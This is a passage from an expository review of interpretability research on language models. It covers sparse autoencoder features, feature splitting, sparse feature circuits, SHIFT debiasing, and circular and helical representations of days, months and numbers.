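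The group also used OpenAI's explain-and-simulate method, replacing GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude and drawing examples from across the activation range. Claude predicted activations considerably better for features than for neurons. In another test, it used the same explanations to judge which tokens a feature or neuron would promote. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

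Two checks in the study's appendix make the automated activation scores less impressive. When the researchers weighted examples by how common they are in real text, many features scored close to zero, because nearly all the weight fell on text where the feature is inactive and a few false positives were enough to ruin the score. They also trained an SAE on a transformer whose weights they had randomly shuffled. The features from the shuffled model had a higher median score than those from the real one, but many were active on only a single token, which makes them trivial to explain. The judgements about promoted tokens are more convincing, since they were no better than chance for the shuffled model, and the human ratings also favoured the real model.

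A dictionary can be full of clear features and still leave out much of what the layer does. To estimate how much this one captured, the group replaced the neuron activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the transformer became at predicting the next token:

share recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with activations set to zero − normal loss)

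If the normal loss were 3.00, and it rose to 4.00 with the activations set to zero but only to 3.21 with the reconstruction, the share recovered would be 79%. The 4,096-feature dictionary recovered 79%, and the largest dictionary, with 131,072 features and the same λ, recovered 94.5%.

These figures probably overstate the SAE's performance. The researchers say in the appendix that a model with its MLP layer switched off may be an especially bad baseline, and that training a new transformer with a small MLP layer gives similarly high percentages. They also expected the remaining loss to depend on many rare features, so recovering the last few per cent could take far more features than recovering the first 79 per cent. The measure also doesn't test whether people can interpret the features.

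### The same features in a second model

To test whether SAE features were accidents of one training run, the researchers matched each feature in the main dictionary with the feature of the second transformer whose activations were most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they did the same with neurons. The comparison favours features somewhat, since each feature had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron only 512.

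Features that were active on the same tokens often had different logit weights. The most extreme pair was active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. Their activations correlated at 0.98, but their logit weights correlated negatively. The only token that either feature strongly promoted was the full stop that follows "pone". The weights on all other tokens looked like noise, perhaps because those tokens were already so improbable after "pone" that training did not correct their weights. When the group counted only the effect on tokens that actually came next in the data, the matched features agreed.

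Both transformers had the same design and training data, so similarity between their features is a weak form of universality. Bricken and colleagues argued for a stronger form, citing similar features in other people's work, including German and French detectors. Later work found more such features in larger models. Neuronpedia lists a feature from Llama 3.1 8B automatically labeled "various forms of the Arabic script", and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports 540 language-specific features among two million in Llama 3.2 1B.

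*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using a single SAE with 32,768 features trained for four language models at once. When two models read the same text, they shared roughly 24 of their 32 most active features, an overlap of about 0.6 (features in common divided by all features in either set). The overlap was just as high for a fifth model left out of the SAE's training. However, the method first converts every model's activations into a common form, which may itself produce some of the agreement.

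Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs trained from different random starts on the same layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, so there may not be one fixed list of features to find.

### Feature splitting

The number of features in a dictionary also changes what they represent. The one-layer model's dictionary had one base64 feature when it contained 512 features in total, three when it contained 4,096, and many more when it contained 16,384. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

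Two of the three base64 features were easy to tell apart, since one responds more strongly to letters and the other to digits. They promote nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature promotes digits much less. This is because two neighbouring digits normally form one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit. The third feature was puzzling until the group noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It turned out to be active on base64 strings that encode readable text, a distinction the team had not thought to look for.

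Features for ordinary words split as well. The smallest dictionary had a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem". Larger dictionaries had separate versions for machine learning, which promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and for abstract algebra, which promoted "quotient" and "subgroup". One dictionary contained over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Some features also merged as the dictionary grew, so they did not form a neat tree.

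A small dictionary can also combine unrelated uses of a word in one feature. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a feature for "God" that makes the model more likely to predict "bless", "forbid" and "damn", but also "-zilla".

Anthropic's short summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* describes dictionary size as a "knob" for setting the resolution. The full paper conjectures that there is an ideal set of true features, which an SAE of unlimited size would find, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser version of it, so the exact size would matter little.

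The L1 penalty is another possible explanation. Suppose a model represents "the" and "physics" as two directions at right angles, with activations of 3 and 4. An SAE with one feature for each has an L1 penalty proportional to 3 + 4 = 7. With a single feature for "the in physics", pointing along the sum of the two activation vectors, it can rebuild the same vector with one activation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A large enough dictionary will therefore tend to contain the combination even if the model stores the two parts separately.

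Bricken and colleagues recognised that the penalty might be pushing the SAE too far towards features for combinations, but suspected that many of the combinations were real. If the model represented "the" and "physics" separately, its logits would be the sum of two effects, one promoting everything that can follow "the" and the other promoting physics words in general. A dedicated feature for the combination can promote just the nouns that follow "the" in physics.

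Later theoretical work has strengthened the case against treating feature splits as facts about the model. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that turns on only while another is active. It therefore cannot contain both a general base64 feature and a "digits in base64" feature that is active only when the general one is, even if the model is organised that way. Dorrell also shows that widening the dictionary keeps refining its categories until each distinct direction in the data has its own feature, so there is no reason to expect the refinement to stop at the true categories. The proofs assume an idealised problem without the limits of a real encoder.

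Experiments on larger models support a similar conclusion. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Others only duplicated information it already had, and some of these resembled several of its features at once. The researchers then trained another SAE on the feature directions of an existing one. It split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which suggests that larger SAEs are not approaching a set of basic units.

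Larger dictionaries can also make general features less reliable. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes feature absorption, in which a general feature stops activating wherever a more specialised one is active, and reports that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow. The Arabic feature does not activate on "al-", which looks like an early example.

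Whether the model itself uses a split is a separate question that an intervention could test. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the features from a split reported in GPT-2 Small have distinct causal roles. The base64 digit feature is better supported than most, because tokenization explains how its logit weights differ from those of its neighbours.

### Chains of features

Features can also interact through the text that the model writes. A feature promotes certain tokens, the model writes one of them, and that token activates another feature at the next step. Bricken and colleagues compare these chains to finite-state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states according to rules. The features in a chain are not connected inside the network, so the chain is not a circuit in the usual sense. Training shaped each feature to predict text, not to work with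 the others, and the regularities of the text link them.

In the simplest chain, a base64 feature promotes tokens that keep the same feature active, so the model goes on writing base64. A chain of two features produces names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. One is active on capital letters and promotes an underscore, and the other is active on the underscore and promotes more capitals. Tamil works similarly, because the model writes most Tamil characters as two tokens. One feature is active on the first half of a character and another on the second. In Chinese, some characters have their own token and others are split, so a feature active on whole characters and on second halves promotes either a whole character or the first half of a split one.

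In the 512-feature dictionary, a chain of four features produces the skeleton of a web page, alternating between HTML tags and indented new lines. The chain is incomplete because the four features don't describe what happens after the model writes "href", which introduces a link. Larger dictionaries split these features further and make the chains more complicated, but they also show behaviour that is not visible in the small one. In one of them, a series of features, each active on a very specific piece of text, reproduces part of "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". The phrase appears in many software licences, and the model had apparently memorised it despite having only 512 neurons.

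## Pythia-70M: features for grammar and gender, joined into circuits

In a model with several layers, a feature can affect which features become active in later layers, so a map of the features also needs to show these connections. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) ran the parallel project that had encouraged Anthropic's group, and described it in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models from EleutherAI with 6 and 24 layers. They mostly decomposed the residual stream, which has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. They used the same loss as Anthropic but a single matrix for both encoder and decoder, so the SAE read each feature along the same direction it used to rebuild the activations.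 Training took less than an hour on one GPU and used 5 to 50 million activation vectors, while Bricken and colleagues used eight billion.

The group scored the features with OpenAI's explain-and-simulate method, using GPT-4 to write the explanations and GPT-3.5 to simulate the activations. They compared 150 SAE features per layer with the stream's individual coordinates, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent.

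In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the SAE features scored far higher than all of these. The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE features were barely better than the alternatives. The scoring method may partly explain this, because late features are often easier to describe by the tokens they promote. The individual coordinates did no better than random directions.

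Many explanations were poor, even in the early layers. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. In the MLP layers, many features were easier to explain than the neurons. But outside the early layers, so many features were dead that a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons might have fewer than half of its features active enough to score.

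### Swapping one name for another

Cunningham and colleagues then tested whether their features could isolate the information behind a particular answer. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". This is the indirect-object task, which earlier researchers had studied in GPT-2 Small. The group ran Pythia-410M on a second version of the sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the feature activations at layer 11. They then ran the original sentence and changed a chosen set of features to their saved values:

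x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

Here x is the residual stream vector at a token, fⱼ is the direction of feature j, cⱼ is its activation on the original sentence, and c̄ⱼ is its activation on the "Vanessa" sentence. The sum covers only the chosen features. If they include every feature that matters, the model should make the same predictions as for the "Vanessa" sentence. The group measured the remaining difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They added features one at a time, using a search procedure to put the most useful ones first, and averaged the divergence over 50 sentences.

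Bringing the predictions equally close to the target took fewer patches with SAE features than with PCA components, and changed the stream less. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the penalty seems to matter. However, the sparsest dictionaries could not get as close to the target, no matter how many features the group patched, because their reconstructions left out some of the information. Reconstruction also lost a lot of information in Pythia-70M. Replacing the layer 2 stream with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model equally uncertain.

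The same study traced a small circuit. One feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M is active inside parentheses and makes the model more likely to predict a closing parenthesis. To find what activates it, the researchers took 20 passages on which it was strongly active, ablated each feature of the previous layer in turn, and ranked those features by how much the last-layer feature's activation fell. Repeating this layer by layer gave a tree of earlier features for things that often come before a closing parenthesis, such as dates and acronyms. An attempt to find such connections from the weights alone failed.

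### Estimating every feature's effect at once

Ablating features one at a time is slow. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) replaced most of this work with a calculation. They trained 19 SAEs on Pythia-70M, one for the embeddings and three for each layer (one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream). Each SAE has 32,768 features, for a total of 622,592. They also applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, a larger open model from Google, using SAEs Google had published.

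The quantity they wanted for each feature was its indirect effect, which is what activation patching measures:

effect = m(clean text, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean text)

Here a is the feature's activation and m is any number calculated from the output. For the clean text "The teacher" and the patch text "The teachers", m could be log P("are") − log P("is"). In this example, a_patch is the feature's activation on "The teachers", and a large positive effect means that patching this one feature makes "are" much more likely relative to "is".

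Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature. Attribution patching, an existing method, estimates it from the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes as a changes slightly:

estimated effect = gradient of m at a_clean × (a_patch − a_clean)

Running the model once on each text gives the activations, and one backward pass, as used in training, gives the gradients for all features at once. Suppose a plural-noun feature has activation 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers", and m rises by 0.5 for every unit of activation. The estimate is then 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is exact.

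The estimate can be badly wrong if the relation isn't linear. Suppose instead that a later ReLU neuron stays at zero until the feature's activation passes 2, after which m rises by 1 per unit. Patching still raises m by 2, but the gradient at zero is 0, so the estimate is 0. Marks and colleagues therefore used a variant based on integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten evenly spaced activations between the two values. Here the ten points run from 0.4 to 4 in steps of 0.4. The five points above 2 have a gradient of 1 and the rest have a gradient of 0, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the change in activation, 4, gives the correct estimate of 2.

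The group compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients did much better. Integrated gradients takes more computation because it needs gradients at ten points. It also can't treat a feature and something downstream of it at the same time, so the computation grows with the number of layers. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports that the method has significant scaling problems.

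Averaging gradients doesn't help when features are redundant. If either of two features is enough to produce a plural verb, removing one changes little, so both may get low scores even though the model depends on having at least one of them.

For behaviours with no natural second text to patch from, Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of setting a feature to zero. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) explains that zeroing is less artificial for an SAE feature than for a neuron, because an SAE feature is nonzero only when it moves the reconstruction away from a baseline.

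### Why reconstruction error is part of the circuit

The SAEs for Pythia-70M failed to explain between 1% and 17% of the variance in the activations, depending on the component. If the researchers had simply replaced the activations with reconstructions, they would have been studying a worse model. They instead wrote each activation vector as

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where fᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of feature i, b is the baseline, and ε is the reconstruction error. Since ε is whatever the other terms miss, the right-hand side equals x exactly and the model's output doesn't change. Each ε then gets an estimated effect like any feature. If a large share of the total effect passes through error nodes, the features explain the behaviour badly, and anyone reading the circuit can see this.

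The circuit consists of the features and error nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a chosen threshold. The researchers estimate the effect of each connection in a similar way. For a connection from feature u to feature d, they multiply the change in u by the rate at which d responds to u and by the rate at which m responds to d. They hold everything between u and d fixed, so that the estimate includes only u's direct influence on d.

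Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour a circuit C reproduces when everything outside it is set to its average activation:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average value. If m is 3.0 for the full model, 0.2 with every node averaged and 2.3 with only the circuit running normally, the faithfulness is (2.3 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 0.75. To test completeness, the group averaged the circuit's nodes instead and calculated the same ratio for the rest of the model. The ideal result is 0, because a positive value means that the circuit leaves out something that can still do the task.

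### Singular and plural across a clause

The main test was subject–verb agreement. The group used four types of sentence opening, such as "The parents" and "The secretaries near the cars", in pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They built circuits on some pairs and tested them on others. Early features often respond to particular words, and the two sets used different words, so the group left out the first third of each circuit when testing it.

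In circuits built from SAE features, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma 2 2B's. Circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half the performance. Ablating a few of the SAE features destroyed the performance, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

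There are two reasons to be cautious about these ratios. First, an error node in Pythia is a vector of 512 numbers, so it is a much bigger unit than a neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested circuits without error nodes. Leaving out the error nodes for the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but leaving out those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Second, they use "neuron" for any single coordinate of the vectors they study, including those of the residual stream, where there was little reason to expect each coordinate to have a single meaning. Other researchers have since built agreement circuits from MLP neurons, and a later section describes their results.

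To see how Pythia-70M does the task, the group raised the threshold until the circuit for sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees" was small enough to label by hand. The model has to choose "have" to agree with "girls", even though the nearer noun, "teacher", is singular. The circuit has two routes:

- Early features at "girls" respond to its being plural, and they feed later features that promote plural verbs in general.
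- Other features respond to "that", the start of the relative clause, and to the end of the clause at "sees". Attention moves the information about the subject to this last token, where another group of features raises the probability of "have" over "has".

Over 85% of the features in this circuit also appear in the circuit for prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The model therefore handles the two grammatical structures in mostly the same way, which would be hard to discover from its answers. Gemma 2 2B's circuit has the same two routes plus features that track noun phrases. One of these features is active throughout a phrase with a plural main noun, except on singular phrases inside it.

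The labelled Pythia circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, and Gemma's has 223 nodes and the same faithfulness. The description above may be correct for the nodes it covers, but about four-fifths of the behaviour depends on nodes that the researchers left out to keep the diagram readable. The 100-node figure was an average over four sentence types, so this type may need more nodes than the others.

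Human raters found the circuit's features easier to understand than random ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the 30 most important features for this task an average of 62, compared with 53 for random SAE features and 33 for random neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and many described a feature's topic but missed grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns".

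Marks and colleagues also produced circuits for thousands of behaviours that nobody had chosen in advance. They collected tokens that Pythia-70M predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped those for which its internal state was similar. One group contained number sequences such as "Step 1", "Step 2", "Step 3". Its circuit combined features that increment many kinds of numbers and letters with much narrower features that respond when the text before a particular number, such as 3, appears again. The model therefore used at least two mechanisms for what looked like a single skill. The researchers call evaluating these groups and circuits an important open problem.

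### Removing gender from a profession classifier

An explanation of a circuit is more convincing if someone can use it to change the model in a way they predicted. Marks and colleagues tried this with a method called SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier was linear and used the average of Pythia-70M's residual stream vectors near the end of the model.

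These labels don't indicate whether the task is to identify profession or gender. The researchers tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender.

The researchers then computed a circuit containing 67 features for the classifier. They looked at the texts on which each feature was most active and the tokens it promoted, and decided whether it was related to profession. One feature was active on words about women in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so they removed it. They kept a feature for nursing words such as "RN". They judged 55 features irrelevant and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies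 with those features still set to zero.

| Method, tested on balanced biographies | Matches profession (%) | Matches gender (%) | Profession accuracy in the worst group (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
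| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time. SHIFT came close to that, and with retraining it predicted profession as accurately as a classifier trained on balanced data. The retraining also tested whether the ablations had removed enough information about gender. Gender still predicted every training label perfectly, so the classifier could have learned to use it again if enough of that information had remained in the activations.

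The concept bottleneck in the table describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 keywords that the researchers chose, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Like SHIFT, it relies on human judgement, but a person has to decide in advance what is relevant. It did worse than SHIFT on Pythia. On Gemma 2 2B, it reached 90.2% accuracy on profession, while SHIFT reached 76.0% before retraining and 95.0% after. Removing 43 of the 46 features in Gemma's circuit had lowered the classifier's accuracy, and retraining restored it without making the classifier rely on gender again.

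Human judgement supplies information that the training data lacks. The training biographies are of male professors and female nurses, so no statistic computed from them can show whether a feature relates to gender or profession, but a person who sees that it is active on "husband" and "née" can tell. Choosing features by human judgement worked as well on average as choosing them with the balanced labels, and better for the worst group. SHIFT also requires features that people can interpret. The researchers gave up on a version that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. They also left some influential Gemma features in place because these were mainly active on the start-of-text marker and nobody could say what they did.

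SHIFT is meant to work even if nobody knows what the unwanted property is, but this experiment was an easy test of that. The researchers had built the dataset, so they knew to look for gender, and gender is visible in individual words.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a later critique, separates the effect of token-level features from that of the rest. Of the 55 features that the researchers removed from Pythia, 10 came from the embedding SAE, whose input is each token's embedding before the model has processed any context. Removing those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% in the worst group, close to SHIFT's results before retraining. Removing the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without removing any features that the model computes from context.

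The critique also reports results for a new classifier trained on the biased biographies after pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" were deleted. With activations from layer 1, the classifier reached 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. At the layer SHIFT used, it reached only 86.5%, so the comparison depends partly on the choice of layer. Still, anyone who already knows that gender is the problem can solve this task without an SAE.

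A reply published with the critique accepts this, but points out that deleting words only works for a correlation someone has already noticed, while reading the features could reveal an unexpected one. It says there is very weak evidence that SHIFT would work where word deletion fails. A better test would need an unwanted property that no list of words can capture. The critique suggests testing whether removing features could make reward models, which score answers during training, favour flattery less.

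## Days, months and numbers: features arranged in circles

The maps described so far treat a feature as one direction, with an activation that measures how strongly the property is present. This suits a property like "this noun is plural" better than it suits the days of the week, because Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. A circle can place every day equally close to the day before and the day after, which is impossible on a line, but it needs two dimensions.

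In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Any two unrelated features can also be plotted on a plane, so they first needed a rule to distinguish one two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional ones.

Under their definition, a feature gives a list of numbers for every text on which it is active. It is reducible if some rotation and shift splits those numbers into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

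- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The parts are never active together. Their example is a separate direction for each breed of dog.

If no rotation and shift does either, the feature is irreducible. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent. On a circle of radius 1, for example, if the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical coordinate must be 0. Real activations never fit the definition exactly, so the group used two scores. The first is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other, across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a single line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

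### Finding circles with an SAE

An SAE feature has only one direction, but several together can cover a circle. Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Two features along the axes could rebuild Tuesday, but the L1 penalty is lower with a separate feature pointing straight at each day, just as it is lower with one feature for "the in physics" than with two. Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial points from a circle. An SAE with two features used both on every point, while one with ten spread them around the circle and used only some at a time.

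Separate weekday features would still have related directions. In the example, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The group therefore clustered SAE features by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results using PCA.

The researchers sorted about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters and looked at roughly half of the clusters. In one, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. The months did so in another, and the years of the twentieth century in a third. On a combination of the two scores, the days ranked 9th of the 1,000 clusters, the months 28th and the years 15th. In Mistral 7B, the researchers inspected about 2,000 clusters and again found the days and months, with "winter" between December and January.

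Seven isolated points would be a weak example of an irreducible feature, because one line can pass through two of them. The group therefore tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" in Mistral. The first moved Monday's point towards Sunday and the second towards Tuesday, so the model can also use the space between the days.

Engels and colleagues found few other clear cases, and did not know whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their clustering missed them.

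### "Two days from Monday"

The researchers asked models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is" to find out whether they use the circles. GPT-2 Small got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, even though it has the circle. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, got 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143, so the researchers ran their interventions on these two models.

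On a circle of the seven days of the week, each day is 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees after the last. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Wednesday is at 102.9. Friday is at 205.7 degrees, and adding five days gives 462.9. Subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 102.9, which is Wednesday again, so passing Sunday requires no special rule. On a circle of months, each step is 30 degrees.

The intervention changed the residual stream at the word "Monday". The researchers fitted a linear map from the stream's top five PCA components to positions on the circle. They then set the position to Friday's, (−0.90, −0.43), and replaced everything else in the vector with its average over all prompts. If the model reads the starting day from the circle, it should answer "Sunday" instead of "Wednesday".

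In the early layers, this worked almost as well as copying in the whole vector from a real prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than copying only the five PCA components, but that comparison is less informative because the rest of the vector could still carry information about Monday. The effects faded after layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the final token.

Engels and colleagues measured success by the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so a negative number means that the new answer had the higher logit. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.58 with the fitted circle and −2.01 with the plane they found by clustering SAE features. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the fitted circle had almost no effect (0.03), while the SAE plane still gave −2.32. These results tie the clustered features to the model's answers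 and suggest that the SAE plane is more stable than the fitted circle.

The experiment shows that these models read the starting day from a circle, but not that they find the answer by rotating around it.

### A helix for numbers

Numbers run in order, but their last digits repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in three models: GPT-J (six billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. They analyzed GPT-J in detail, whose neurons are simpler than Llama's.

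They collected GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 360 and looked for patterns that repeat at regular intervals. The clearest short periods were 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100, partly because it was strong in the data and partly because people count in tens. For numbers below 100, there was also a direction along which the value rises steadily. Their formula for the vector of a number a combines all of these:

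h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a matrix fitted to the data. With a single period, the formula describes a helix, a curve that circles while it climbs. With four periods it has nine terms, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call it a generalized helix.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles on each circle. For 37 + 25:

| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 25 | Total, less full turns | What the total says about the answer |
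| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | Even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Ends in 2 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | 62 |

The circle in the last row has a separate position for every number from 0 to 99, but 62 and 63 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would change the answer. On the circle with period 10, they are 36 degrees apart. The authors suspect that the models use circles because the extra ones protect against such errors. As a preliminary check, they fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors and did sums by adding positions along it. The fit was very close (R² = 0.997), but fewer than 20% of sums with answers up to 100 came out right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

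The proposed procedure is called the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on tiny transformers trained only on modular arithmetic. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b, and MLP layers 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the logit of the answer.

The researchers tested the helix by activation patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the vector at that number, and measured how much the logit of the intended answer rose. Inserting the real vector for the intended number raised it by up to 8.34. The vector calculated from the helix formula raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for nine PCA components and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no such effect, so the formula cannot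 fit just any data. Removing the helix's dimensions from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the entire vector.

Individual neurons fit the account fairly well. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons, with the rest set to their averages, were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. Replacing those neurons' inputs with values from a helix-like formula preserved roughly three-quarters of the performance.

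Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where or how GPT-J combines the two angles, and this step is still unexplained. A model could use the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but this requires multiplying two quantities, and a neuron in GPT-J only passes one weighted sum through a nonlinear function. The helix also did worse than PCA on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the number vectors probably contain something else. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the answer had a weaker effect than in the other two models, which may mean that Llama also adds in other ways.

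GPT-J's mistakes give some further support to this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Numbers ten apart have the same position on three of the four circles. The errors probably don't come from failing to carry the one, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common in sums that required a carry. The researchers conclude that the errors more likely arise in the later layers, which turn the helix into an answer. *The Shape of Addition*, which studies sums of more than two numbers, also attributes errors to noise in converting a continuous internal value to a digit.

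### Six months after August

The weekday circle and the number helix suggest two ways for a model to work out which month is six months after August. It could move six steps around a circle of 12 months, or it could convert August to 8 and add 6. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds the numbers to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

They trained a procedure to find a small subspace of the residual stream that carries a chosen quantity, such as the starting month. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number of months at the last token and get the expected answer more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the answer became available. The same happened with weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Yet they could not reliably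 find a circle of months or days at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

Patching between tasks gave more direct evidence. Copying the subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". In the other direction, copying it from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model answer 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but patching them produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. The model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Those answers make some sense because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100.

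The group also fitted circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 to ordinary sums and used them to steer the answers to calendar questions. For example, turning the circles to the angles for 6 instead of 7 should change the answer to "four months after March" from July to June. The answers generally changed as intended, but only when the group enlarged the circles to ten times their normal size, so the usual caution about strong steering applies.

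In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, appear to do the addition for all the tasks, in separate clusters for different periods. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general circuit like this is a reason to trust the model on unseen sums, as long as the circuit continues to control the output. This condition matters for questions such as "twenty months after October", which the model gets wrong. Patching revealed the correct sum of 30 in 63% of cases, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

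These results are consistent with the earlier patching experiment. Feucht and colleagues also found the weekday and month circles at the word that names the day or month, where Engels and colleagues had intervened. But a circle at the input was a poor guide to how the model calculates, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody has shown that Mistral 7B adds in the same way.

Much of the 2026 evidence on curved representations comes from Goodfire, whose researchers worked on this study and the ones below. One outside check, a post on a personal website titled *Algorithms in a real LLM*, reports reproducing the fitted number circles with independent code.

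### One curve, many entries

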